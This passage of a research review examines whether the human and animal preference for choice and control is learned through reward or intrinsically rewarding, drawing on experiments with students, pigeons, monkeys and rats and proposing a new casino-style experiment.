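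These percentages count people and don't show how strongly each of them felt. In another experiment, 44 students decided on every trial whether to pick a box or leave it to the computer, and they picked for themselves 78% of the time. They did so about as often when they could leave it to the computer by waiting as when they could also press a button, so they weren't just looking for something to do. But when the researchers asked about a further 20 rounds and offered "indifferent" as an answer, 23 wanted to choose, 17 were indifferent and four preferred the computer. The 83% average from the first two experiments probably includes many people who would have been nearly as happy either way.

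The later experiments changed what participants did before they decided:

| Before deciding, participants had | Participants | Preferred to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Tried both blocks | 163 | 83.4% |
| Only read about both blocks | 254 | 72.0% |
| Tried both blocks while doing a memory task | 80 | 66.3% |
| Done the same, but with instructions to choose at random | 38 | 44.7% |
| Tried both blocks, with nothing to gain from either box | 21 | 52.4% |

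### Does trying it make people like it more?

Responses from the 254 people who only read about the task show that adults already prefer to choose before they have any experience of this game, as the lifelong-learning proposal predicts. For a closer comparison, Shoval and colleagues kept only the 199 readers who had believed the boxes would really appear. Of these, 73.4% preferred to choose, compared with 83.4% of those who had tried both blocks (p = .02).

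The researchers infer from this difference that the act of choosing is itself reinforcing. If the preference came only from a lifetime of good outcomes, they argue, a few dozen more choices should hardly have changed it. The simple learning rule supports a stronger argument than theirs. Under that rule, a cached premium should have shrunk with practice, if only slightly, because both blocks gave the same rewards, but it appears to have grown.

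However, the readers and the triers were different samples, and people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Most readers took part online after hearing about the study from others, and competed for three prizes of about $75. The triers took part in a laboratory and expected money for each point. One group of 55 readers also took part in a laboratory, and 76.4% of them preferred to choose, 7 percentage points below the triers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between groups of these sizes about a quarter of the time.

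Careless answers could also explain the difference. If 30% of the readers had answered at random and the rest had preferred choosing as often as the triers did, 73.4% of all readers would have preferred choosing. The evidence therefore only weakly suggests that practice strengthens the preference. An experiment would settle the question if it randomly assigned people to decide before or after playing, in the same laboratory and for the same pay.

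### How practice could strengthen an old value

Even a real increase in the preference for choosing could come from past learning. Reading about a task might remind people only faintly of past choices, whereas clicking on boxes feels like choosing. Suppose a player has learned over her lifetime to place a premium of 0.4 on choosing, and gets no intrinsic reward from it. When she reads the instructions, half of the premium carries over to the new task, giving 0.2. When she plays, 90% carries over, giving 0.36. With a learning rate of 0.001, fifty equally paid trials in each block reduce this only to 0.34. Her preference therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.34, even though choosing now gives her neither extra pay nor intrinsic reward.

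Cockburn and colleagues' amplified learning would let recent trials also add to the stored value of choosing, even when payoffs are equal. If 1, 3 and 5 points are equally common, and a player learns 1.5 times as fast from pleasant surprises that follow her own picks, she will come to value those picks at about 3.29 points instead of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty trials are more than enough for this shift. The participants' similar estimates of their winnings count somewhat against this explanation, but a stored value need not match the winnings someone would report. For the same reason, the similar estimates are better evidence against an illusion of control than against lifelong learning.

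Given these possibilities, a looser version of the lifelong-learning proposal could still be true. If practice does strengthen the preference, people cannot be relying only on a value that the instructions bring fully to mind and that a hundred trials do not change. But the act of choosing could bring to mind a value learned earlier in life without being rewarding in itself.

### What the enjoyment ratings add

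Comparing ratings after the first block avoids the problem of comparing separate samples. In each experiment, some participants began by choosing and others by following the rectangle, and neither group yet knew about the other block. Those who chose reported more enjoyment (6.6 versus 5.2 in the first experiment and 6.9 versus 5.3 in the replication). Among people who had only read about one of the blocks, average expected enjoyment was the same for choosing and following the rectangle (5.9). So playing produced a difference in enjoyment that people did not foresee from a description.

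The ratings are better evidence of a reward during the task than the gap in preferences is, but the pleasure could still be learned, like that of Mill's miser, and people would report it just as they would an innate pleasure. The ratings also don't show that choosing was pleasant, since following the rectangle may have been dull.

Shoval and colleagues mention early results from their laboratory suggesting that people with major depression, which dulls pleasure, have a weaker preference for choice. That would fit a preference that depends on enjoyment. But dulled pleasure could also have made these people's past choices less rewarding, so that they learned to value choice less.

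### Choosing with a number in mind

In the third experiment, students had to remember how many points the previous box had held while they played, and the computer tested them on it seven times in each block. The researchers expected this memory task to reduce the pleasure of choosing but to have much less effect on a value learned over a lifetime. Of those who chose as they liked, 66% still preferred to choose for themselves. The figure was 68% among those who expected the memory task to continue in the third block and 64% among those who expected it to stop, so people were not handing over the choice just to make the memory task easier.

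The experiment had no group without the memory task, so the fall from 83% is again a comparison between separate samples. The load might also have interfered with memory instead of pleasure. A student holding a number in mind may not notice that choosing has brought rewards in similar situations. But students were asked about the third block after both loaded blocks, when they no longer had to remember a number. Interference with memory could therefore explain the lower preference only if its effect lasted, for example because students formed an opinion of each block while playing it and relied on that opinion afterwards.

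After the first block with the memory task, students who had chosen rated their enjoyment at 7.5 and those who had followed the rectangle rated theirs at 7.0, compared with 6.6 and 5.2 in the first experiment. If the ratings are comparable across experiments, the memory task narrowed the gap by making it more enjoyable to follow the rectangle, not by making it less enjoyable to choose. Perhaps the task gave bored students something to think about. If so, some of the usual preference for choosing is a wish to escape boredom, which is neither a reward from choosing nor a memory of past rewards.

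Choice-induced preference change probably doesn't explain the effect of load. Leotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people came to like what they had chosen even when their attention was divided.

### When the pick does not matter

A third group in the same experiment had to choose as randomly as possible, and only 45% wanted to choose again. Shoval and colleagues conclude that choosing is rewarding only when people follow their own preferences. But choosing at random takes effort, and these students found the memory task harder when choosing than when following the rectangle (4.5 against 3.3), so they had a practical reason to let the computer choose.

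The last experiment took away any reason to prefer one box to another. Each box held a number, and the participant had to say whether it was the right answer to a sum. Both blocks again ran for 50 trials, and participants gave the correct answer before moving on. This time 11 of the 21 participants preferred to pick the boxes themselves. When asked to divide 50 more rounds between themselves and the computer, they kept 27 on average.

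This counts against the idea that every pick carries an intrinsic reward, but a sample of 21 people is too small to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the share who preferred to choose runs from 29% to 76%. That range excludes the 83% found among people who had tried the original task, but includes the 72% found among those who had only read about it.

Learning explains the result equally well. Choosing has mostly brought rewards when people cared about the outcome, so a cached value could attach to choices with something at stake and leave people indifferent to picking between boxes of sums. A planner would also be indifferent, because she gains nothing by picking. An intrinsic reward may come only from choices that express a preference, as the researchers believe. The experiment narrows down which choices people like but doesn't show where that liking comes from.

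Other evidence suggests that a choice can be enjoyable even when it changes nothing. Shoval and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Kunar and others in which some people supposedly chose one of three conditions without knowing what they were. Everyone then did the same visual search, and those who had "chosen" enjoyed it more but performed worse.

Shoval and colleagues also suggest that choosing may strengthen whatever people already feel by making them more engaged, rather than being pleasant in itself. People would then enjoy choosing when they could win points, feel little about it when solving sums, and dislike it when every option was bad. Leotti and Delgado's experiments with losses, described earlier, gave mixed evidence for the last prediction.

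### Why the learned share is not 72%

The two figures do not cleanly separate the effect of past learning from that of the act of choosing, so they do not show that 72% of people prefer choosing because of past learning and about ten in a hundred more because of the act itself.

An adult who has always enjoyed choosing knows this before she plays a game with boxes, so her stored value for choosing includes her past enjoyment as well as any better outcomes. If choosing has usually brought her 0.2 in better outcomes and 0.2 in pleasure, she has the same premium of 0.4 as somebody whose choices have brought outcomes worth 0.4 more. Both would prefer to choose once they had read the instructions. The 72% can therefore include people with an innate liking for choice, and the extra ten points can include people whose old values came back to them as they played.

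The percentage of people who choose an option is also a poor measure of how much they value it. People with no preference would split evenly, so 72% is only 22 points above indifference. In a common model of noisy choice, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option rises in proportion to its extra value, the premium would have to be about 60% larger to raise the share from 73.4% to 83.4%. The share would rise just as much if the premium stayed the same and the noise fell by 37%. Trying the blocks might reduce the noise by making people surer of what they are choosing between.

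To estimate how much of people's preference for choice is learned, researchers need to know, or change, what choosing has brought those people. *Choice versus no choice*, a review, cites several studies in which a person's history of rewards affected the preference. Across the studies it covers, 103 of 131 participants preferred having a choice, but most of the studies found that the preference did not last. This could be because the cached value of choosing faded or because the pleasure of choosing wore off.

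### Keys that make something happen

Karsh and Eitam have also looked for the reward in pressing a key and seeing an effect, which is simpler than choosing between boxes. Their *Motivation from Control* (2015) proposes that the process of selecting an action is sensitive to how much control each action gives, apart from what its outcomes are worth.

*How agency shapes behavior and performance* (Karsh, 2026) reviews the main experiments. In 2013, Eitam and colleagues found that people pressed a key faster if each press immediately caused a visible change, even when a running score already showed them how well they were doing. Karsh and Eitam later found that people also pressed such keys more often, although the effect was irrelevant to the task and favouring those keys made them do worse. *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship* (Tanaka and colleagues,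 2021) found that the gain in speed was specific to particular pairings of a cue and an action. People made the same movement faster after a cue linked with immediate effects than after one linked with delayed effects.

In Karsh's experiment on choice, 55 students saw a red or blue circle on each trial and had to press one of two keys at random. For some students, the circle flashed white if they pressed left for red or right for blue, and for the others the rule was reversed. The flashes earned them nothing, and favouring them went against the instruction to press at random. Even so, 68% of their presses produced a flash. The 30 students who could name the rule afterwards produced a flash 78% of the time. The other 25 did so 56% of the time, which was significantly above chance only in a one-sided test.

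It isn't clear that these students were seeking control. For any given colour, one key made the circle flash and the other did not, so a student who always avoided the flash would have had as much control as one who always produced it. Instrumental divergence is a property of the pair of keys, so it cannot explain why a student favoured one of them. The students may have liked seeing that they had done something, or they may just have liked flashes.

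To separate these two possibilities, researchers can vary whether the effect depends on the action. According to Karsh, a 2022 study by Hemed and others did this and found that this dependence influenced how often people chose an action. In another of Karsh's experiments, both kinds of press led to a flash, either immediately or after 600 milliseconds. In the second half of the task, presses with an immediate flash were 4 milliseconds faster on average, so speed did not depend only on seeing a flash. But this experiment measured speed and accuracy in following arrows, not which key people preferred.

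A liking for immediate effects could come from a lifetime of learning. Adults have learned from light switches, doorbells and keyboards that a prompt response means an action has worked, and that an action that works usually leads to something they want. A flash could therefore be a conditioned reinforcer. The lack of payment does not rule this out. Nor does the importance of timing, because signs of success have usually come quickly.

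Even an innate liking for immediate effects would not explain the preference for choosing boxes, because a click opened a box at once whether the participant had chosen it or the computer had marked it.

After the flashes stopped, Karsh's students did another 200 trials in which arrows indicated the key to press. They were still 3 milliseconds faster, and about one percentage point more accurate, on the combinations of colour and key that used to produce a flash. They had retained some learning from the flashes, but because they did not choose which key to press in these trials, the experiment cannot show whether they would have kept favouring those keys, or for how long.

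## Changing the reward history of control

An experimenter can add to an adult's decades of choosing but cannot undo them. The strongest design available for adults randomly assigns people to three groups. Choosing earns the first group more than not choosing, earns the second the same, and earns the third less. The experimenter then makes the payoffs equal and tracks everyone's preference over many trials. Because assignment was random, a difference in preference between the groups should come from what they earned in the experiment. Any preference they still share after that difference has faded must come from something else.

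No known completed study, including those from 2025 and 2026, has all of these features, although a recent one may have been missed. A few small experiments on choice have some of them, and larger experiments on mental effort have more.

### Paying people to choose

In *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice* (Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez, 2011), seven undergraduates played two versions of a computer game of chance. In one version, the student picked any three of eight numbers. In the other, the computer picked the three numbers and the student decided only their order. At first, none consistently preferred the version with more choice. The researchers then rewarded them for selecting it, and their preference for it rose at once. The preference remained higher in later sessions, when both versions brought equal rewards, and for five of the seven the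 change was strong and lasting.

The researchers began the extra rewards at different times for different students. If each student's preference changes just after her extra rewards begin, practice and outside events are unlikely to be the cause. The preference lasted after the extra rewards that produced it ended, as a cached value predicts. But students might also have kept choosing in case the extra rewards came back. The experiment also had no students with the opposite history, so it can't show whether different histories would lead to the same preference.

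Experiments with young children come closer to providing the opposite history. In *Shifting preferences for choice‐making opportunities through histories of differential reinforcer quality*, Drifke, Tiger and Gifford (2018) worked with five preschoolers and found that pairing either choosing or not choosing with better or larger snacks could shift a child's preference toward it. Gifford, Drifke and colleagues (2021) paired one condition with immediate treats and the other with delayed ones, and the children's preferences again shifted toward the condition with the better reward history, here the immediate treats.

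So children can learn to prefer not choosing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a preference for choice always prevails. But Gifford and colleagues delivered the better and worse treats intermittently, among trials on which both conditions gave the same treats. A child could therefore reasonably have kept picking the no-choice condition in case the better treats returned. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to stop the pairings permanently, make this clear to the children, and record which condition they picked over many equal trials.

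### Paying people for mental effort

In 1992, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger set out a theory of *learned industriousness*. As *Training Willpower* describes it, someone who keeps receiving larger rewards after hard tasks comes to take the feeling of effort as a sign that a large reward is coming. Early experiments supported this. According to *The pleasure of effort*, rats and children persisted longer and worked harder if experimenters had previously rewarded them for a hard task rather than an easy one.

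Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) tested adults in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*. In their laboratory, 121 students did 15 blocks of a memory task, pressing a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. After each block they received between 1 and 60 cents. For 63 students, the payment rose with the block's difficulty and with their effort, which the researchers estimated from the timing of each heartbeat. The other 58 received random payments from the same range.

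All the students then did 50 addition problems, choosing from five levels of difficulty. They knew that they would not be paid for these problems and that nobody would tell them how well they had done. Students who had earlier been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, against 2.87 for the others. The difference was significant when the researchers adjusted for how good the students thought they were at maths (p = .029), but not quite significant without the adjustment (p = .055).

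Five online experiments, with 1,457 people in total, repeated the design but based the payments on difficulty alone. Together they found a small effect (d = 0.22, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.33). Only one of the four smaller experiments was significant by itself, which is unsurprising because an experiment with about 120 people per group has only around a 40% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The fifth, with 500 people, found a clear difference (p = .001).

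People knew that the addition problems were unpaid, so a plan to earn money can't easily explain these choices. If effort had acquired a cached value, though, that value should have faded as people kept doing hard problems without pay. With a learning rate of 0.05, only 8% of it would remain after 50 visits. But the difference between the groups held steady in the laboratory and, if anything, grew online. The cached value may change more slowly, or people who began with hard problems may simply have stuck with them.

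Clay and colleagues conclude that effort itself gained intrinsic value. They mean this in the autonomous sense, since 15 minutes of payments had created the value. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether people came to enjoy effort or only to treat it as a sign of reward. They also can't rule out a brief bias towards demanding tasks in general, as opposed to effort. *The pleasure of effort*, a follow-up, reports physical signs of pleasure during mental challenges, though this pleasure could itself be learned.

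No participant in Clay and colleagues' experiments learned that effort is poorly rewarded. The researchers suspect that people often learn this in ordinary life, because schools and employers mostly reward success and people fail more often at hard tasks. If so, people's usual dislike of effort is partly a negative cached value.

Practice without a special reward for effort may do little to change how much people value effort. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, eight weeks of intense jumping had no reliable effect on how much students valued physical effort, how their ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to it, or how hard they chose to work on a different task. The trained students rated effort more highly than the untrained ones in one task, but ratings from before the training accounted for the difference.

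These results apply only partly to control, because a person can work hard at something whose outcome she can't affect, and because most people start out avoiding effort but liking choice. The effort experiments do show that a short history of reward can change a preference in a new task, and that the change can last at least 20 minutes without pay.

### Cached values for goals

A cached value of control would also have to attach to something more abstract than a movement. In the standard rat experiments, the value attaches to pressing a lever. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris propose that habit can also select a goal, which a person then plans how to reach. They report that people do this spontaneously in a task that requires several decisions in a row.

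Two buttons in the casino might both open the free-choice room. The player presses the left one and finds a banknote on the floor, which she knows a stranger dropped. A planner would ignore this luck when choosing a button next time. A cached value for the movement would draw her back to the left button. A cached value for the goal would make both buttons more attractive, because both lead to the room she was trying to enter.

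A person with a cached goal can easily look like a planner. If the casino moves the doors, she will find the new way to the free-choice room, even though her reason for going there is out of date. Pursuing control flexibly and cleverly is therefore no evidence that she has checked whether control is still useful.

Experimenters can also mistake a memorised sequence of actions for a cached value. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, by Morris and Cushman, discusses this problem in the *two-step task*. A person presses one of two buttons, which brings up a green or a yellow screen, and then presses another button for a chance of reward. The left button usually brings up green. If it brings up yellow and a reward follows, a planner will switch to the right button, which usually leads to yellow. A model-free learner will press left again, but so will someone who has joined the two presses into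 one routine and repeats it because it worked. An experimenter studying control can avoid this confusion by swapping the doors at random, so that no fixed routine leads to the free-choice room.

### A casino with three histories

A full experiment on control might look like this. The protocol is an illustration, and nobody has run it.

Both rooms contain the same two machines, one that always drops blue tokens and one that always drops red. In the forced-choice room, the player clicks on whichever machine the computer marks. Both colours pay the same within a room, but during training the rooms pay differently:

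| Group | Free-choice room | Forced-choice room | Premium learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pays more | $0.80 | $0.50 | +0.3 |
| Choosing pays the same | $0.65 | $0.65 | 0 |
| Choosing pays less | $0.50 | $0.80 | −0.3 |

The experimenter sends every player into each room 100 times, so all three groups earn the same in total. With α = 0.05, 100 visits are enough for the outer groups to learn 99% of the difference in pay. Both rooms then pay $0.65 for another 100 visits each. The experimenter still chooses the room for each visit, so no player can avoid either one. To keep costs down, she pays each player for ten visits chosen at random.

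Every so often, she asks players whether they would pay a few cents to visit the free-choice room once more instead of the forced-choice room, or would need to be paid a few cents to do so. The amount that leaves a player indifferent is that player's premium. One randomly drawn answer takes effect after the last visit, so the questions don't give players extra experience with the rooms during the experiment.

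The rooms' names, colours and positions should also change from visit to visit. Otherwise, players may learn to like the room with the purple door. If the only reliable sign of good pay is who picks the machine, players can only learn to value that.

A drawback of paying by room is that control accompanies good pay in the first group without causing it. The experimenter could make control the cause by hiding a better machine in the free-choice room, but careless players would then have a worse reward history than careful ones. Paying by room gives everyone in a group the same history, so it would be sensible to start with that and try the other version afterwards.

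Now suppose that the players also have a premium of 0.1 that did not come from the casino. Under the simple learning rule, their average premiums after payoffs become equal would be:

| Visits to each room at equal pay | Choosing used to pay more | Choosing always paid the same | Choosing used to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 | −0.200 |
| 10 | 0.280 | 0.100 | −0.080 |
| 20 | 0.208 | 0.100 | −0.008 |
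| 50 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.098 |

By the end, less than 0.2% of each newly cached difference remains, and the groups barely differ. The players who used to earn less by choosing start to prefer choosing after 22 visits, although they have never earned more by choosing in the casino.

Data from groups on both sides are much easier to interpret than a single fading curve. The gap between the outer groups is 0.6 × (1 − α)ⁿ whatever premium they share, so the experimenter can estimate the learning rate α from it. The average of the outer groups is the shared premium, because the effects of their new histories cancel out.

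### What the meeting point shows

If the groups' premiums converged at zero, there would be no evidence of an intrinsic reward for control in this setting, or of a lasting value from earlier life. If they converged above zero, the pay in the casino could not fully explain why the players like to choose. Another group could go through the same training with two machines that both drop the same colour, so picking would not affect the outcome. If this group's premium converged at the same level, the shared premium would be for picking, whether or not it gave the players control.

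A positive meeting point could still come from past rewards. If the 0.1 were a value cached over a lifetime, and it changed with a learning rate of 0.001, it would fall only to 0.090 after 100 visits. If measurements of the change varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the experimenter would need more than 10,000 people to detect that fall nine times out of ten.

Adding visits would help far more than adding people. After 1,000 visits to each room, the old value would have fallen to 0.037, and about 240 people would be enough. But a cache that learned ten times more slowly would still be at 0.090, and a genuine pleasure in choosing might wear off over so many visits and be mistaken for a fading cache.

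This doubt depends on how the brain combines old and new values. If it adds them into one prediction and corrects both parts with the same error, the fast part will learn to cancel the slow part. In the example, the fast part would settle at about −0.1 and the total premium would still fall to zero within 100 visits. A lifelong value would outlast the experiment only if the brain corrected it separately. Kim and colleagues found fast and slow circuits in monkeys, which suggests this is possible, at least for the values of pictures.

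The difference between the groups might also stop shrinking before it disappears. If it then lasted through hundreds more visits and several breaks, a history of reward would have produced a preference that no longer depended on reward. That would be better evidence for Allport's claim than his example of the sailor, although slow learning would remain a possible explanation until the experimenter measured how fast these players learn about rooms in general.

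A successful experiment would show that rewards can create a preference for control, but it would not prove that adults learned their existing preference in the same way. To find out whether rewards usually create this preference, researchers need subjects whose earlier experience is known, such as animals reared with or without control.

### Running the experiment

One hundred visits to each room are enough only if players learn quickly. Shrinking the gap between the outer groups from 0.6 to 0.01 takes 80 visits to each room if the learning rate α is 0.05, 203 if it is 0.02, and 408 if it is 0.01. At ten seconds a visit, 100 visits to each room take 33 minutes in total, and 408 take more than two hours. The experimenter should therefore estimate α in a small pilot and, if necessary, spread the visits over several days.

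If paying people for choosing affected them as weakly as paying for effort did in Clay and colleagues' online experiments, she would also need about 435 players in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference between two groups.

Instructions can separate planning from cached value. Before the first equally paid visit, half of each group would read that both rooms will pay $0.65 from then on, and would immediately answer a question about their preference. The other half would learn of the change only by visiting the rooms. If the gap between the groups closed at once among the instructed players, that would be a sign of planning, but a gap that stayed open would not be, provided that these players correctly predicted the new payments.

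Boredom is harder to remove. Clicking on a marked machine is dull, so the forced-choice room should require as much attention as the free-choice room, for instance by making players search for the mark. The group whose pay never changes may also get bored sooner than the other two. Both of that group's rooms could alternate between $0.50 and $0.80 during training, so that all three groups experience a change when every visit starts to pay $0.65.

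Most of the remaining problems would leave a recognisable pattern in the data:

| Problem | What the data would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training was too short | No gap between the groups at the first question | Train for longer |
| Players learned to like particular rooms | A gap in the old rooms but none in a new pair | Vary the rooms more during training |
| Too few visits at equal pay | A gap that is still shrinking at the end | Add visits |
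| Boredom, fatigue or fading novelty | All three groups drift together, and rebound after a week's break | Shorten the sessions |
| Disappointment over lost pay | The group that used to earn more by choosing drops below the others | Change the pay gradually |
| Distrust of the announced prices | Players predict the next payment wrongly | Pay for correct predictions |

Disappointment could be confused with a loss of interest in choosing. Clay and colleagues note that rewarding people for a task can reduce their own interest in it once the rewards stop, so they measured the preference for effort on a different task. That effect would also make the players who used to earn more by choosing drop below the others. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could test a group that takes the same cut in pay for choosing but never earned more by choosing than by not choosing.

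## Testing infants and animals whose experience of control is known

Infants and laboratory animals have shorter or better-recorded histories of making choices than adults do. A two-month-old baby has had few chances to affect anything, and researchers usually have records of a laboratory animal's age, its housing and the tasks it has learned. If an infant or animal prefers control before control has ever brought it a reward, it can't have learned that preference from reward.

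Few experiments meet that standard. Experimenters can't tell animals what each option leads to, so the animals have to try each one many times, and they often get food for choosing while they learn.

### Mazes and lighted keys

In 1970, Voss and Homzie reported that rats in a maze preferred a path that offered a choice of routes over a direct path, although both led to the same outcome. They concluded that choice has intrinsic value, a conclusion Munuera and colleagues call "open to debate". A path with several routes also offers more variety, so a rat that likes exploring would take it even if the rat didn't care about choice.

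Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, found that pigeons prefer free choice too, but his free-choice option had two keys to peck and his forced-choice option only one. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, therefore gave both options the same number of keys. A pigeon first pecked at two white keys. Every so often, a peck on one led to the free-choice stage, or a peck on the other led to the forced-choice stage. The share of pecks on each white key measured the bird's preference.

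Both stages lit four more keys. Pecking a green key brought food after a fixed wait, and pecking a red key brought nothing. The free-choice stage had three green keys and one red, and the forced-choice stage had one green and three red. The two stages therefore had the same number of lights, the same two colours and the same information value:

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ = 0.811 bits

The pigeons consistently preferred the free-choice stage. Careless pecking probably doesn't explain this, because the strength of the preference did not depend systematically on how well the birds kept to the green keys.

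However, both stages gave the pigeons control, because whether food came depended on whether they pecked green or red. If the formula for instrumental divergence is extended to four keys that a bird pecks equally often, it gives 0.811 bits for both stages. A pigeon that found divergence rewarding would have had no preference. The stages differed in how many keys worked, so the result is evidence that pigeons like having several good options, not that they like control.

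Catania and Sagvolden did not settle where the preference comes from. A pigeon may have learned that whatever it wants at the moment is more often available where it can choose, or evolution may have favoured birds that prefer free choice.

Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, repeated Catania's two-key experiment with hens and found the same preference. In that version, a hen that favoured one white key could enter the stage behind it more often. When Goldsmith changed the schedule to even out the entries, the preference weakened. She expected a shorter wait at the white keys to strengthen it, but shortening the wait did not restore it.

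Pigeons sometimes avoid choice. Goldsmith describes a 1981 experiment by Hayes and others in which the free-choice stage offered a red key, which gave a short period of food immediately, and a green key, which gave four seconds of food after a delay. The forced-choice stage offered only the green key. When the red key gave two seconds of food, the pigeons strongly preferred the free-choice stage and always pecked red. As the researchers shortened the red key's food period towards a quarter of a second, the birds came to prefer the forced-choice stage. A cached value could produce this change, since every lapse into pecking red would lower the stored value of the free-choice stage. The pigeons might still have found choosing rewarding, but not enough to make up for the lost food.

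Suzuki (1999) ran a similar experiment with long-tailed macaques. The monkeys preferred to choose even when the other option led straight to the alternative they liked best, and the preference grew with the number of good alternatives. Suzuki varied how likely each alternative was to give a reward, so the selection bias described earlier could have contributed to these results. In that example, the bias grows from 0.137 with two machines to 0.205 with three, so more alternatives would look more attractive even to a monkey that didn't like choosing.

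### Monkeys that choose the order of their work

*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) cites a 2014 experiment by Perdue and colleagues that matched the outcomes more closely. Six capuchins and five rhesus macaques used a joystick to do four short computer tasks for food pellets. Each block contained all four tasks, and a monkey could earn up to 16 pellets per block.

At the start of a block, the monkey picked one of two icons. The choice icon let it decide the order of the tasks. The other icon set the order for it, either by repeating the order the monkey had last chosen or by shuffling the tasks at random. The phases ran in this sequence:

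| Phase | Order set by the other icon | Monkeys that significantly preferred to choose |
|---|---|---|
| New icons every 50 blocks | The monkey's own last order | 0 of 11 |
| Same icons for about 500 blocks | The monkey's own last order | 0 of 5 |
| New icons every 50 blocks | Random | 0 of 11 |
| Same icons for 500 blocks | Random | 6 of 11 |
| Third set of icons, after 500 blocks with each earlier set | Random | 11 of 11 |
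| New icons for 500 blocks | The monkey's own last order | 1 of 11 |
| Second new set, 500 blocks | The monkey's own last order | 4 of 10 |
| Third new set, 500 blocks | The monkey's own last order | 4 of 10 |

Choosing was useful when the alternative was a random order, because a monkey could put its favourite tasks first. If these were also the quickest, its pellets came sooner. The six monkeys that first developed a preference picked the choice icon about two thirds of the time.

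Repeating the monkey's own order removes nearly all of this advantage, so only those phases properly test whether the monkeys like choosing. At first, capuchins picked the choice icon 53.5% of the time and macaques 51.9%, and no individual differed reliably from chance. Some monkeys came to prefer choosing, but only after about 2,000 blocks in which the alternative had been a random order.

This sequence is what one would expect if choosing had acquired a cached value while it was useful. But a cached value should have faded in both species once choosing stopped being useful. Between the last two sets of icons, the number of monkeys that preferred to choose fell from two to none among the capuchins but rose from two to four among the macaques. The macaques may have become quicker at finding out which new icon led to a choice. A comparison group that never had the random phase would have shown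 whether the monkeys needed a history of useful choices or only more practice.

A statistically significant preference could also be small, since with about 480 test blocks, picking the choice icon 54% of the time is enough. The test treats each block as independent, so a monkey that tends to repeat its last pick could reach significance too easily. But if habit alone explained the preferences, some monkeys should have favoured the other icon, and none did.

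Most of the monkeys showed no preference for choosing in most of the phases in which the computer repeated their own order. Englund and Cronin nevertheless write that the monkeys kept their preference in these phases, and they count choice as a primary reinforcer, meaning a reward that needs no learning. All the monkeys were at least four years old and had already learned to choose the order of such tasks in earlier experiments, so even those that preferred to choose can't show that the preference is unlearned.

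In another experiment, capuchins chose between two icons with different risks but the same average reward. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless the monkey picked it again. The capuchins sometimes picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen. They may have valued having both options, but they may also have been keeping a possible source of food in case the other one got worse, or reacting to an object that was about to vanish.

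### Working for food that is free

Many animals will press a lever for food even when a dish of the same food is beside them. This behaviour, called *contrafreeloading*, looks like a preference for earning rewards, but training is an obvious alternative explanation. Most of the animals had learned to press when pressing was the only way to eat, so they could have been acting on a cached value.

In a 1977 review, Steve Osborne argued against several explanations of contrafreeloading, partly by claiming that untrained animals readily learn to work for food when free food is available. Welker and Weidenman (1978), in *Do rats and pigeons readily acquire instrumental responses for food*, accepted that trained rats and pigeons keep working, often for more than 90% of what they eat in a session, but found very little evidence about untrained animals. In one experiment, four rats lived for about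 100 days with a lever and a full dish of food. They averaged between 8 and 53 presses a day and got only 2.1% to 13.5% of their food that way. In another, two pigeons learned to work for grain within four days. They worked much less when a transparent shield kept them from the grain they had earned, so they were not working only for the pleasure of making something happen.

Osborne (1978), in *A note on the acquisition of responding for food*, defended his claim but offered to replace "readily" with "reliably". The two sides also disagreed about the four rats. Welker and Weidenman noted that two of them began pressing more only on the 30th and 48th days, while Osborne cited the experimenters' report that three of the four pressed consistently within several days. Judging whether the rats had learned depends largely on what counts as learning. Osborne suggested that an animal has learned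 once it presses a working lever consistently more than an identical lever that does nothing. By that standard, a rat that gets 2% of its food from the lever can count as having learned to work, even though it hardly prefers working.

Osborne suggested that the rates were low because a rat that has not yet discovered the lever eats only from the dish, which may bias it towards the dish later. Carlson and Riccio (1976), in *Experience with the reinforcer and the preference for earned rather than free*, had similarly found that rats showed a weaker preference for earning pellets if they had eaten them free in their home cages or just before the test. Changing the flavour of the pellets at the test also shifted rats towards the free food. Carlson and Riccio suggest that the taste of a familiar pellet had become a signal to press again, which would make part of the preference a learned response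 to the pellets.

The best evidence from untrained rats comes from *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (Coburn and Tarte, 1976). Coburn and Tarte raised four rats in bare surroundings and four in enriched ones for 39 days, then moved each to a chamber with a lever and a dish. The rats from bare surroundings soon pressed for 43% to 79% of their food, while the others hardly pressed at all.

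Enriched cages usually give rats more to handle and explore, so if the preference came from earlier success in affecting things, one might expect rats from those cages to show it more strongly. Instead, the rats from bare surroundings did. But they were extremely active and may have hit the lever by accident more often. The others rarely left the dish, so they had little chance to discover what the lever did, and any that never discovered it couldn't show whether they would have liked using it.

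Animals also have practical reasons to contrafreeload, that is, to work for food when the same food is freely available. Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food*, argue that an animal samples the poorer source to keep track of it, since it may unpredictably become the better one. They note that very hungry animals do not contrafreeload, which makes sense if the benefit of working comes later. Bean et al. (1999) point out that starlings, rats and pigeons all contrafreeload, although experiments with the same species have supported the theory that animals feed in the way that gets them food fastest. The two findings are easier to reconcile if an animal has to sample several places to find the best one.

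Contrafreeloading is an indirect test of a preference for control, because a rat that eats from the dish decides when and how much it eats, just as it does at the lever. A direct test would let the rat choose between a chamber where its lever presses deliver the pellets and one where the same pellets arrive at the same times whatever the rat does.

### Growing up with control

Experiments on early experience use this kind of matching, called *yoking*. One subject's actions produce an event, and a second subject receives the same event at the same time without causing it.

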